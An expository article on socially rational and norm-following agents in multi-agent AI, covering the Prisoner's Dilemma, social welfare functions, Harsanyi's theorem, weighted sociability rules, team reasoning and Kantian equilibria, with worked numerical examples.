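# Socially rational and norm-following agents: from individual rationality to social welfare in multi-agent AI

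## Why individually rational agents can fail as a group

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that act in one environment, each choosing its own actions to reach its own goals. Examples include robots in a warehouse, trading programs in a market, and assistants built on large language models that book and bargain for different people. Socially rational agents choose actions based on the effects on the group as well as on themselves. Norm-following agents keep to standards of what members of the group should, may or must not do. Researchers developed both because agents that each do the best they can for themselves may together produce a result they would all have preferred to avoid.

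### What a rational agent does

The theory starts from a single agent and its *utility*, a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Few actions have a certain outcome, so the agent uses *expected utility*, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short corridor, with a utility of 10 if it is clear and 2 if it is blocked, or a longer route with a certain utility of 7. If the robot estimates a one-in-four chance of a blockage, the corridor has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, so the robot takes it. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility for itself is *individually rational*.

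In 1981 the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed describing intelligent machines at a "knowledge level", by what they know and want rather than how their programs work. One law governs behaviour at that level, a looser principle of rationality that requires no numbers: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. David, Sichman and Coelho (1999), in *On being responsible*, consider this looseness a strength because the principle fits both agents that maximise utility and agents with too little computing power to do so.

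Neither formulation requires selfishness. In *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (1998), the record of a panel discussion by Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, Castelfranchi called rational decision theory an "empty shell". An agent can be equally rational in pursuing money, art, approval or the good of its neighbours. Castelfranchi complained that economists grant this and then assume selfishness anyway, without saying so. According to Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, designers of agents did much the same, mostly equating rationality with maximising a "self-biased" utility function. The group failures begin with agents of this kind.

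### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two robots with different owners work in the same building. Each can stop to report blocked corridors to the other, or save itself the bother. With no reports at all, each robot has a utility of 1. Reporting costs the robot that does it 1 in lost time and is worth 2 to the other. In the standard vocabulary a robot that reports *cooperates* and a robot that keeps quiet *defects*. The payoffs are then as follows, with the row robot's first:

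| | Column robot cooperates | Column robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row robot cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row robot defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. If the column robot cooperates, the row robot gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column robot defects, the row robot gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so the row robot does not need to predict what the other will do. If the column robot cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating has an expected utility of 2*p* and defecting has one of 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, which is always larger by exactly 1. A cautious agent that considers only the worst case also defects, because defecting guarantees at least 1 while cooperating may yield 0. The column robot has the same payoffs, so both defect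 and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions from which no agent can gain by switching while the others stay as they are. Mutual defection is the only one in the table. If both robots cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one defects, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. If both defect, a robot that switches alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.

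A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no such change is possible. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it raises each robot's payoff from 1 to 2. The other three outcomes are Pareto optimal because moving from any of them to another would leave at least one robot worse off. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) point out in *On the emergence of social conventions* that, in a version with different payoffs, the only stable outcome is also the only one of the four that is not Pareto optimal.

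Neither robot has made a mistake, and talking would not be enough to help them, because each would still gain 1 more by breaking a promise to cooperate than by keeping it. A binding promise can help them cooperate. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, let each agent announce a list of joint outcomes it would accept, then had both carry out an outcome that appeared on both lists. Each agent can list its favourite outcome, in which it alone defects, but it knows that a rational partner will never accept that, so it loses nothing by also listing mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is then the only outcome on both lists, so both agents cooperate. The proof assumes that each agent knows the other to be rational in this way, and that something compels both to honour the deal.

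A *social dilemma* is a situation in which two or more agents each gain by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does so than if no one does. A robot that reads the other robots' reports but sends none of its own is a *free rider*.

### How well the group is doing

Pareto improvement is a modest standard. It is enough to fault mutual defection, but it gives no way to choose between mutual cooperation and an outcome in which one robot takes 3 and leaves the other with 0. For that one needs a *social welfare function*, a rule that turns the utilities of all members into one ranking of outcomes for the group. Three are common:

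- The utilitarian function is the sum of the members' utilities.
- The egalitarian function is the utility of the worst-off member.
- The Nash product is the members' utilities multiplied together.

The sum, the minimum and the product of the agents' payoffs all rank mutual cooperation first, with values of 4, 2 and 4. The sum ranks one-sided defection above mutual defection (3 against 2), while the minimum and the product both rank it below (0 against 1).

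Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, observe that work on multi-agent systems usually assumed that social welfare was the sum of the agents' utilities. They treat the choice of measure as a design decision that depends on the application. Where several owners have paid jointly for a satellite, each expects a fair share of its time, so the egalitarian measure, which is the utility of the worst-off agent, may suit best. In an internet marketplace whose traders owe one another little, the sum reflects the total profit. Both measures require utilities to be comparable between agents, and Rosenschein and Genesereth warn that utility theory does not ordinarily allow this comparison.

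### Rules of the road

Groups can also fail when their members' interests don't conflict. Two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each only needs to get past. If both keep right, or both keep left, each gets 1; if one keeps right and the other left, they block each other and each gets −1. Shoham and Tennenholtz use these payoffs for their *coordination game*. It has two Nash equilibria, both Pareto optimal, and individual rationality gives a robot no reason to expect one over the other, so if each robot tosses a coin to pick a side, they will block each other half the time.

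What they lack is a *convention*, a pattern that all follow because the others do. Once every robot in the building keeps right, no robot gains by keeping left, and the pattern needs no police. A *social law* is a restriction on the actions open to agents that a designer fixes before they act, as when the programmers of all the robots agree to rule out any plan that involves driving on the left. (Shoham and Tennenholtz use "convention" more narrowly, for a social law that leaves each agent a single action.)

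A *norm* is a standard of what agents in a group should, may or must not do. Keeping right becomes a norm once drivers disapprove of those who keep left, but norms matter most where a convention would not hold by itself. For example, drivers should not enter a junction unless they can clear it. Each gains a few metres by pushing in, but if all do, nobody moves. Such a norm usually has a *sanction* behind it, a penalty that other agents or an institution impose on an agent that breaks it, such as a fine or a blast of the horn. In the table of payoffs, defection always brings exactly 1 more than cooperation, so a sanction that is certain to follow and lowers the defector's payoff by more than 1 makes cooperation the better choice even for a selfish robot.

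At least among people, sanctions only partly explain compliance with norms. *The Rules We Live By*, a chapter on social norms, agrees that norms of fairness, reciprocity and promise-keeping can transform games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. But it argues that much compliance is automatic and unreflective, and doesn't always follow from weighing costs and benefits.

### Helpful agents, selfish agents and open systems

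In the early 1980s, researchers who built systems of several agents called their field distributed artificial intelligence, and they rarely considered selfish agents. In the Contract Net, a scheme for assigning tasks, an agent announces a task, others bid by honestly reporting how well they expect to perform it, and the best bidder gets the job. Agents do not consider what they will receive in return. In another project, sensing stations each tracked vehicles in their own area and combined their results into one map. Rosenschein and Genesereth named the premise behind such work the "benevolent agent assumption", meaning that agents have identical or at least non-conflicting goals. They thought this too narrow, since vehicles from two allied armies share some goals but not others, as do two automated secretaries scheduling a meeting for their employers.

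Agents that share a goal and are willing to help can still get in each other's way, as Durfee and Rosenschein describe in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*. An important task can go unclaimed because the agents suited to it are busy with work that others could have done. Sensing stations can swamp their neighbours with superfluous data or send them after an unimportant track. Durfee and Rosenschein add that an observer who saw only this behaviour could not tell whether the agents shared a goal.

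The other school borrowed from economics the assumption that each agent maximises its own payoff. Its members could not program the agents to share and tell the truth, so they looked for conditions under which selfish agents would choose to. They held the environment fixed and placed no limit on how manipulative the agents could be, whereas the first school assumed well-behaved agents and tested them against lost messages and broken sensors.

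Both approaches were awkward in *open systems*, whose agents have different builders and may come and go. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a real plan to populate a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. No one person could make all the robots benevolent, and nobody would want to reprogram them all whenever one arrived or left. If the robots settled each conflict as it arose, they would either overwhelm a central arbiter with pleas or have to negotiate at every step.

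Private information also makes negotiation between selfish agents difficult. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, give the example of two cars approaching an intersection. Each can infer the other's goal from its lane, but not how much the other values getting through, and a car that has to declare this value may do better by misstating it. The problem is worse in an open system, where new agents bring strategies that the designers of the rules have not encountered. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore wanted rules that each agent would follow out of self-interest. They accepted the drawback that a self-interested agent will not in general take a lower utility just to raise the group's total.

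Hogg and Jennings (1997), in *Socially Rational Agents*, called the traditional decision rule "solipsistic" and asked for a balance between the needs of the agent and those of the system. They were following *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents*, in which Jennings and Campos would let an agent take an action if its joint benefit exceeds its joint loss. In the panel discussion on rationality, Castelfranchi said that an autonomous agent could be made to heed the collective interest either by outside incentives, such as a tax on pollution, or by internal motives, such as sympathy and group identity. The economist Ken Binmore had no faith in such motives. He replied that a workable society cannot rely on people being saints and has to accept that they will respond to their incentives.

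Researchers have developed five main answers. A designer can build agents that give the welfare of others some weight alongside their own when they compare actions. Agents can reason as members of a group, where each works out what the group should do and then does its part. Agents can stay self-interested while a designer arranges the incentives so that the selfish choice also serves the group. Agents can obey rules fixed by a designer, even when they would prefer to act otherwise. Finally, agents can enter a community without knowing its norms and learn them from what its members do and what they punish.

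## Agents that count the welfare of others

A designer who wants agents to serve the group can include the welfare of others in the rule each agent uses to compare actions. Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, illustrate this with a mattress that has fallen onto a road. In their simulation, a car that steers round the mattress loses 5 units of time and one that stops to remove it loses 10. Selfish cars all steer round it, so the mattress stays there and each later car also loses 5. A car that gave other cars' delays the same weight as its own would stop if it expected at least two more cars, because it would lose an extra 5 but save them at least 10 in total. Software agents encounter similar obstacles, such as locks that a crashed program has left on shared data.

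Other remedies work poorly for the mattress. An incentive scheme would need someone to notice which car stopped and to pay it. A rule fixed in advance would need a designer who had anticipated the mattress. A central controller could order a car to stop, but Hogg and Jennings object that such designs sacrifice the agents' autonomy to the needs of the system. An agent with some concern for others needs only an estimate of who gains and who loses, which it can make even in situations that no designer foresaw. A selfish driver who is just passing through has no reason to move the mattress, but would still keep right once everyone else does. *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents* (2008) therefore overstates the case when it argues that agents without any interest in one another could coordinate only by accident.

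### The social level

Jennings and Campos proposed a *social level* directly above Newell's knowledge level, for matters that involve several agents, such as cooperation and competition. They hoped it would let people analyse the behaviour of a whole system without studying the inner workings of each agent.

Like Newell's level, Jennings and Campos's has a law of behaviour, the *principle of social rationality*. It permits a member of a responsible society to select any action whose joint benefit exceeds its joint loss. Joint benefit combines the agent's gains with those of the rest of the society, and joint loss combines their losses in the same way. If three cars are following, moving the mattress has a joint benefit of 15 and a joint loss of 5, so the driver may stop. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between the two robots, sending a report brings the sender a loss of 1 and the receiver a benefit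 of 2, so the sender may send it.

Since only the totals matter, it makes no difference who bears the loss. An action passes the test if the agent loses 5 and others gain 6, or if the agent gains 6 and others lose 5. The principle is also weaker than Newell's, because a socially responsible agent *may* select an action that passes, whereas an agent that follows Newell's law *will* select an action that leads to its goal. If several actions pass, the principle does not rank them.

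According to Mohamed and Huhns, Hogg and Jennings's first version, from 1997, ranked possible actions by subtracting losses from benefits for the agent and for its society, then adding the two results. Hogg and Jennings also defined separate expected utilities for the individual and the society, so that a selfish agent could give more weight to individual utility and a social agent more to social utility.

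### From self-interest to altruism

Kalenka's *On Social Attitudes* is a preliminary survey of the attitudes agents can bring to solving problems together and the commitments that follow from each. Kalenka and Jennings (2002) turned this into a formal framework in *Distinguishing social agent behaviour*. Their agents reason explicitly about three possible beneficiaries: the agent itself, particular subgroups of agents, and the system as a whole. Different combinations of these produce attitudes ranging from pure self-interest to pure altruism.

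A hypothetical example shows why subgroups matter. Suppose a robot can clear a blocked corridor, which would lower its own utility by 3, raise the combined utility of the other robots on its team by 2, and raise that of the rest of the building by 2. A purely self-interested robot would not clear the corridor. Neither would a robot that counts only itself and its team, because the net change is 2 − 3 = −1. A robot that counts everyone would clear it, because the net change is 4 − 3 = 1. If the robot's own loss rose to 5, only a pure altruist, which ignores its own losses, would clear the corridor.

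Kalenka and Jennings also included a *benevolent* attitude. According to Mohamed and Huhns, an agent with this attitude accepts every request for help. Many researchers used the word this way, which gave benevolence a bad reputation. Castelfranchi wrote that universally benevolent agents would be neither autonomous nor rational, and d'Inverno, Luck and Wooldridge also held that an agent that always tries to do what others request is not autonomous. Mohamed and Huhns reply that this objection is about obedience. Their own benevolent agent helps without being told to, expects no immediate reward, and does not let helping keep it from its goals. For example, a car taking a heart patient to hospital drives round a mattress in the road instead of stopping to remove it. In their simulation, each car has a time limit for completing the road, and a benevolent car removes mattresses until it has no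 time to spare. The number of cars behind it therefore does not affect its decision.

Hogg and Jennings found two gaps in Kalenka and Jennings's framework. It did not account for the limited time and computing power that agents have for social reasoning, and it had no procedure for an agent that belongs to several groups at once. Hogg and Jennings's own rule, which replaced the list of attitudes with a pair of numbers that an agent can adjust, dealt mainly with the first gap.

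### The weighted decision rule

Hogg and Jennings, in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, let each agent give every action *a* a score:

*W*(*a*) = *w* × *u*(*a*) + (1 − *w*) × [*v*₁(*a*) + *v*₂(*a*) + … + *v*ₙ(*a*)]

Here *u* is the agent's own utility, and *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are its estimates of the utilities of the *n* other agents. The agent's weight on itself is *w*, and 1 − *w* is its *social weight*. The agent scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score. Hogg and Jennings write the two weights as separate numbers, but the weights add up to 1 in all five settings they used. The last column below, calculated from the weights, gives the most that an agent would sacrifice to bring one other agent a gain of 1.

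| Setting | Own weight : social weight | Largest sacrifice for another's gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 : 0 | 0 |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 : 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Balanced | 0.5 : 0.5 | 1 |
| Social tendency | 0.25 : 0.75 | 3 |
| Selfless | 0 : 1 | no limit |

The names can mislead because the social weight applies in full to each of the other agents, not to the others as a group. A balanced agent with ten neighbours therefore gives itself one eleventh of the total weight. Its score is half the sum of everyone's utilities, so it ranks actions exactly as the utilitarian social welfare function does. An agent with a social tendency counts each neighbour three times as heavily as itself.

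A more general form of the rule gives each acquaintance its own weight, so an agent can favour its team or ignore an acquaintance by setting that weight to zero. A negative weight makes an agent *envious*, as in a scheme by Brainov, mentioned by Hogg and Jennings, in which envious agents take others into account "in a negative sense".

To apply the rule, each agent would ideally know the utility functions of all the others. Hogg and Jennings call this infeasible in practice, so their agents rely on estimates and correct them as they interact. The amount of calculation also grows with the number of acquaintances. Hogg and Jennings thought it manageable for tens of agents, their main target, but prohibitive in most cases for hundreds or thousands.

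The rule would be simpler if *W* were called the agent's utility and the agent maximised that. The agent would make the same choices and count as individually rational in the ordinary sense. Hogg and Jennings rejected a single "amorphous" utility function because it hides how and why the agent decides as it does. If a robot refuses to help, its designer wants to know whether it gives the others too little weight or underestimates what the help is worth to them. These faults need different repairs, and a single number does not distinguish them. Keeping the parts separate also lets an agent that is short of time drop some acquaintances from the sum or change its social weight while it runs.

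### Harsanyi's theorem

Hogg and Jennings could have multiplied the utilities, or considered only the worst-off agent. They took the weighted sum from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that it follows from three premises:

1. Each member of the group is rational under risk, which means that it ranks gambles by their expected utility.
2. The social ranking of outcomes is rational in the same sense, so that it too ranks gambles by the expected value of a number, the social utility.
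3. If every member is indifferent between two alternatives, the social ranking is indifferent between them as well.

Under these premises, social utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that affects no choice.

The main step of the proof uses two robots and a fair coin. Let (1, 0) be an outcome in which the first robot has a utility of 1 and the second has 0. Let the social utility of (0, 0) be 0, that of (1, 0) be *A*, and that of (0, 1) be *B*. The proof compares two gambles. In the first, heads gives (1, 0) and tails gives (0, 1). In the second, heads gives (1, 1) and tails gives (0, 0). In both gambles, each robot has an even chance of getting 1, so its expected utility is ½ and it is indifferent between them. By premise 3, the gambles also rank equally in the social ranking. By premise 2, the social utility of the first gamble is ½(*A* + *B*),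 and that of the second is half the social utility of (1, 1). These must be equal, so the social utility of (1, 1) is *A* + *B*.

Other amounts work similarly. If an outcome gives the first robot 0.3 for certain and the second nothing, both robots are indifferent between it and a gamble with a 30% chance of (1, 0) and a 70% chance of (0, 0). Its social utility is therefore 0.3*A*. Together the two steps make social utility *A* times the first robot's utility plus *B* times the second's, and the argument extends to any number of agents. Premise 3 makes social utility depend only on the members' utilities, premise 2 makes the social utility of a gamble the average over its outcomes, and only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies both.

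The coin example also shows why critics are most likely to reject premise 3. The first gamble always leaves one robot with 0. The second always treats the two alike, and its worst-off robot gets ½ on average. An egalitarian would therefore prefer the second, but premise 3 rules this preference out because neither robot shares it. Hogg and Jennings acknowledge that a rule of this kind can produce decisions that are unfair to some members.

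Harsanyi's theorem justifies adding utilities in the weighted rule but does not determine the weights, so a designer who accepts all its premises still has to choose them. Even a purely selfish agent, which gives a weight of 1 to its own utility and 0 to that of others, satisfies all three premises. A stronger version of premise 3, which requires the social ranking to prefer any Pareto improvement, makes every weight positive but still allows weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The weights also have a definite meaning only if the utilities of different agents are comparable, which Hogg and Jennings assume.

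### How much concern the Prisoner's Dilemma requires

In the two robots' Prisoner's Dilemma, it is possible to calculate how much concern is enough. Suppose the row robot puts weight *w* on itself and 1 − *w* on the column robot. Its scores, which combine its own payoff with the column robot's, are then:

| | Column robot cooperates | Column robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row robot cooperates | 2*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 | 0*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − 3*w* |
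| Row robot defects | 3*w* + 0(1 − *w*) = 3*w* | 1*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 |

If the column robot cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3*w*, or *w* ≤ 2/3. If the column robot defects, the condition is 3 − 3*w* ≥ 1, which again gives *w* ≤ 2/3. A robot whose weight on itself is below 2/3 therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other robot does, and at exactly 2/3 defecting is equally good. The balanced, social-tendency and selfless settings all meet the condition. The selfish tendency's weight of 0.75 is slightly too high, so a robot with that setting defects just like a purely selfish one.

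Two robots below the threshold will cooperate without a binding promise, a sanction or a prediction of what the other will do. Each can still weight its own utility almost twice as heavily as its partner's. The rule changes only how a robot scores the outcomes, so a robot that cooperates with a selfish partner still gets 0 while the partner gets 3.

The threshold depends on how much the helper loses, *c*, and how much the other agent gains, *b*. An agent helps when (1 − *w*)*b* ≥ *wc*, or *w* ≤ *b*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 2/3. If *b* is only slightly larger than *c*, it falls to just above ½. A balanced agent therefore helps whenever the other agent gains more than the helper loses, as the principle of social rationality permits.

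Agents can also give too much weight to the welfare of others. Suppose that when a robot helps, it lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the other robot's by only 1. The threshold is now 1/3, so two balanced robots would not help each other, but two robots with a social tendency, whose own weight is 0.25, would. Each of these gains 1 and loses 2, so both end up worse off than if neither had helped. This is also a social dilemma, but it arises because each robot does what looks best for its partner rather than for itself.

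Changing the weights cannot fix failures of coordination. When two robots meet head-on in a corridor, each robot's utility always equals the other's, so the scores are the same for every value of *w*, and a robot that gives the other's welfare a large weight is no better able to choose which side to take.

### Deciding whether to borrow a bulldozer

Hogg and Jennings tested their rule in a simulated park. Each agent, called a fireboss, protects one region with a few bulldozers, which it can lend to other firebosses. An agent's utility depends on how much land it loses. Suppose a fire breaks out in fireboss A's region. A can fight it alone or first ask B or C for a bulldozer. Borrowing may save land, but it takes time, the neighbour may refuse, and a neighbour that lends a bulldozer is more exposed if a fire starts in its own region.

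The following numbers are invented. If A fights alone, it loses 20 hectares. A has not dealt with either neighbour before and gives each an even chance of agreeing. If a neighbour refuses, the delay raises A's loss to 22 hectares. B is close, and with B's bulldozer A would lose only 10, so A's expected loss from asking B is ½ × 10 + ½ × 22 = 16. C is further away, and with C's bulldozer A would lose 14, so its expected loss from asking C is 18.

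B's region is dry, with a 40% chance of a fire that would destroy an extra 30 hectares if B had lent its bulldozer. That is an expected loss of 12 if B agrees, and of 6 when A is only deciding whether to ask. C has a 10% chance of a fire that would destroy an extra 20 hectares, which makes 2 if C agrees and 1 when A is deciding. A counts each hectare lost as −1 and leaves out whatever the neighbours would lose in any case. Its scores are as follows, with the best in each row in bold:

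| A's own weight | Fight alone | Ask B | Ask C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (selfish) | −20 | **−16** | −18 |
| 0.75 (selfish tendency) | −15 | **−13.5** | −13.75 |
| 0.5 (balanced) | −10 | −11 | **−9.5** |
| 0.25 (social tendency) | **−5** | −8.5 | −5.25 |
| 0 (selfless) | **0** | −6 | −1 |

A asks B for help if its own weight is above 5/7, asks C if the weight is between 1/3 and 5/7, and fights alone if it is below 1/3. Asking C is best for the park as a whole, with an expected loss of 19 hectares, against 22 if A asks B and 20 if it fights alone. A selfish fireboss asks B, exposing B's dry region to save its own land. A selfless one fights alone and lets 2 of its own hectares burn to spare C an expected loss of 1.

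The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the estimates. In Hogg and Jennings's system, all agents start with the same estimate of how likely a neighbour is to agree, and they revise it as neighbours accept or refuse. If A learned that C always refuses, A would lose 22 hectares by asking C and gain nothing, so a balanced A would fight alone.

### Should the rule refer to goals instead?

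David and colleagues accept the idea of a social level but think that its law should refer to goals. Newell's law mentions an agent's goals and leaves open how the agent chooses between actions. The principle of social rationality prescribes a calculation, although the point of the social level was to ignore how agents work inside. David and colleagues consider this a contradiction and draw four complaints from it:

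- A group can also do well or badly by achieving its goals or failing to, and utility leaves out this motive for acting.
- Maximising utility takes computing power that some agents lack.
- The aim of maximising utility is hardwired, so an agent cannot set it aside for a competing goal. Companies sometimes buy a newspaper at a loss for the sake of prestige, and David and colleagues doubt that the principle can represent this.
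- Joint utility does not explain why agents form organisations or how an agent comes to be benevolent.

The alternative comes largely from the work of Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, who trace social behaviour to *dependence*. An agent depends on another when it needs that agent's abilities or resources to reach one of its own goals. This gives it a reason for *goal adoption*, or taking on the other's goal as its own. Mohamed and Huhns list three kinds that Castelfranchi distinguished. Adoption is *terminal*, or benevolent, if the agent expects nothing from it, *instrumental* if it serves some goal of the agent's own, and *cooperative* if the two agents share the goal. For example, people who feed chickens in order to eat them are instrumentally adopting the chickens' goal of growing.

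In the panel discussion on rationality recorded by Binmore and colleagues, Castelfranchi added that goals are not interchangeable. An agent that maximises utility considers all the goals it might pursue and puts its effort where it will gain the most utility, whereas an agent with real motives starts from its currently active goals and looks for ways to achieve them.

David and colleagues therefore replace the single principle with five. An agent may select an action that leads to one of its own goals. It may adopt a goal of another agent it depends on. It may rely on another agent's belief that an action will serve a goal, even if it does not know this itself. The last two principles concern benevolence. An agent may adopt another's goal because one of its own actions would achieve that goal, and it may do something simply because another agent wants it to. A responsible agent follows as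 many of the five principles as its resources allow.

The best reply starts from Castelfranchi's own view that rational decision theory is an empty shell, in which utility is only a device for choosing among whatever motives the agent has. On this reading, the weighted rule is compatible with the agent having goals. The firebosses' goal is to save land, and the utilities measure how much land each action is expected to save. The rule can also include prestige if the designer gives it a value.

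Agents need such a record because goals conflict. David and colleagues drew up their five principles on the assumption that agents do not interfere with one another's goals, and left conflicts to further principles. But the bulldozer case is a conflict. The principles permit B to keep the bulldozer, because that serves B's goal of protecting its own region, and also to lend it, because A wants it to. All five principles are permissions, and none gives B a way to distinguish a 40% chance of losing 30 hectares from a 10% chance of losing 20. Hogg and Jennings similarly complain that Castelfranchi's approach addresses philosophical questions but leaves open how to build the agents.

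The complaint about computing power is fair, and Hogg and Jennings concede most of it. They also admit that nobody has a comprehensive answer to where the utility functions should come from or how to combine them. Dependence offers a reason to help, and some designs with weights rely on a similar one. In *Socially Conscious Decision-Making* (Glass and Grosz, 2003), agents weigh the value of a task against "brownie points" for loyalty to the group. They accept choices that are worse for them individually because a better-off society will benefit them in the long term. If that were the only reason to help, though, a selfish agent that looked far enough ahead would help just as much without a social weight.

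Giving weight to others' welfare changes what an agent does when it is unlikely to get anything in return. The driver who stops for the mattress does not depend on any of the cars behind, so an agent that helped only because it depended on others would drive on. David and colleagues can explain why the driver stops only with their two principles of benevolence, which do not rest on dependence either. They also suggest that maximising joint utility could be one goal among others, which an agent activates when it is useful. The remaining disagreement is whether concern for the group should be a fixed part of the decision rule or a goal that the agent can give up.

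## Agents that reason as members of a group

Two robots have to lift a crate that neither can lift alone, and each must choose a door to wait at without hearing from the other. If both go to the north door, each gets a utility of 2. The south door is further from the crate, so if both go there, each gets only 1. If they go to different doors, the crate stays where it is and both get 0. Game theorists call this the *Hi-Lo game*. Here north is High and south is Low:

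| | Column robot chooses High | Column robot chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Row robot chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row robot chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that virtually everyone who plays this game in experiments chooses High. Individual rationality does not justify that choice, however. Both robots choosing High is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing Low. A robot should therefore choose High only if it thinks its partner has more than a one-in-three chance of doing so, and its partner is in the same position. The standard assumptions give neither robot a reason for even that much confidence.

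Gold and Colman argue that a player cannot justify choosing High by assuming that the partner is equally likely to choose High or Low. Under that assumption, High has an expected utility of 1 and Low has one of ½. But the partner can reason too, so if the argument were sound, the partner would also follow it and choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them. They admitted that this was a stopgap, and Harsanyi later dropped it.

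Concern for the partner does not help either. In Hi-Lo, as when two robots meet head-on in a corridor, the two agents' utilities are always equal. Changing the weights in the decision rule therefore does not change any option's score, and a selfless agent evaluates its options just as a selfish one does.

### What should we do?

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory of *team reasoning*, in which an agent works out what *we* should do and then does its own part, rather than working out what it should do given what it expects others to do. In Hi-Lo, a team reasoner compares the four combinations of actions, finds that High with High is best for the pair, and goes to the north door. It avoids the circular reasoning because it ranks the combinations before predicting its partner's choice.

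Gold and Colman distinguish two changes that occur when an agent reasons as a member of a group. The agent adopts the group's preferences, as agents with a social weight also do to some degree. It also treats the group as the one making the choice, and only this second change solves the Hi-Lo game.

*Solving social dilemmas by reasoning about expectations* (2021) follows a schema by Lecouteux to set out how software agents can reason as a team. Two agents who belong to a team and identify with it must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Of the four possible combinations, the team prefers the one with the highest collective payoff, which is mutual cooperation. Each member wants to choose what the team prefers, so each cooperates. The last step also works as a rule about expectations. If a team is playing a game and an action is optimal for some role in it, the others can expect the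 agent in that role to take that action.

The same reasoning leads the two robots to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but so does the weighted rule, for any own weight below 2/3. The approaches differ in a harsher version, where a robot that cooperates alone gets −2 instead of 0. A balanced robot, which scores an outcome at half the sum of the payoffs, now values mutual cooperation at 2, mutual defection at 1 and one-sided cooperation at ½. It should cooperate if its partner does and defect if its partner defects, so its concern for the partner has made the game very like Hi-Lo. The same happens with any own weight between 0.4 and 0.8. Team reasoners can go further and choose mutual cooperation, the better of the two equilibria.

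### Who is on the team?

All this assumes that the agents identify with the group, that is, think of it as a single agent with a single objective. Bacharach regarded identification as psychological, depending on whether a player sees the problem in terms of "we". In his theory, each player identifies with probability ω (omega), and those who identify maximise the team's expected payoff, allowing for the chance that others do not.

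In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, a team reasoner cooperates even if it is certain that its partner will defect and leave it with 0, because one-sided cooperation gives the pair a total of 3 and mutual defection gives only 2. In the harsher version, cooperating alone lowers the pair's total from 2 to 1, so the robot cooperates if ω is close to 1 and defects if ω is close to 0.

Sugden's theory does not require this of anyone. As Gold and Colman describe it, players reason as a team only if everyone stands to gain and each has some assurance that the others are doing the same, perhaps from a public announcement or an established practice. In his later work, gains are measured against the payoff that a player can guarantee itself alone, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That version also allows arrangements that beat this benchmark but are not the best available. Meeting at the south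 door would qualify, so the theory no longer explains why people choose High.

### What if everyone did the same?

The economist John Roemer reaches similar conclusions without assuming that agents reason as a team. His slides (Roemer, 2018) contrast a "Nash player", which looks for the best strategy given what others are playing, with a "Kantian player", which looks for the single strategy it would most like everyone to play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Kantian player compares only mutual cooperation, worth 2 to it, with mutual defection, worth 1, so it cooperates. Roemer denies that this is altruism, since the player cooperates because that best serves its own goal. In a *Kantian equilibrium*, no agent would want everyone to change their action in the same way.

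The rule works best when agents are in identical positions and should all do the same thing. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) analyses Douglas Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, in which twenty agents can each send in their name for a prize, but an agent wins only if no other name arrives. Nobody wins if all the agents send their names or if none do. Without communication, the best common strategy is for each agent to send its name with a probability of 1/20, and even then nobody wins about 62% of the time. If the agents can exchange random numbers, they can add them up, divide by twenty and let the remainder pick the one agent that applies, so somebody always wins. Istrate proves that finding the best common randomised strategy is NP-hard in general, even with two players, so no known algorithm solves the problem quickly in every case.

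Ties are another difficulty. If three robots have four equally good meeting points and each picks one at random, all three meet only one time in sixteen. Team reasoners have the same problem, because they too need one outcome that is better than the rest.

When agents differ, "the same" change needs a definition. In Roemer's *multiplicative* version, everyone scales their action up or down by the same factor, and in his *additive* version, everyone adds the same amount. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) shows that cooperating under the multiplicative version can leave a player worse off. Two players have incomes of 1 and 3. Each can contribute to a public good, and each one's utility is the total contributed multiplied by the income they keep. If both act selfishly, the poorer player gives nothing and the richer gives 1.5, for utilities of 1.5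 and 2.25. In the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, both give half their income. The total contributed rises to 2, but the poorer player's utility falls to 1 while the richer player's rises to 3.

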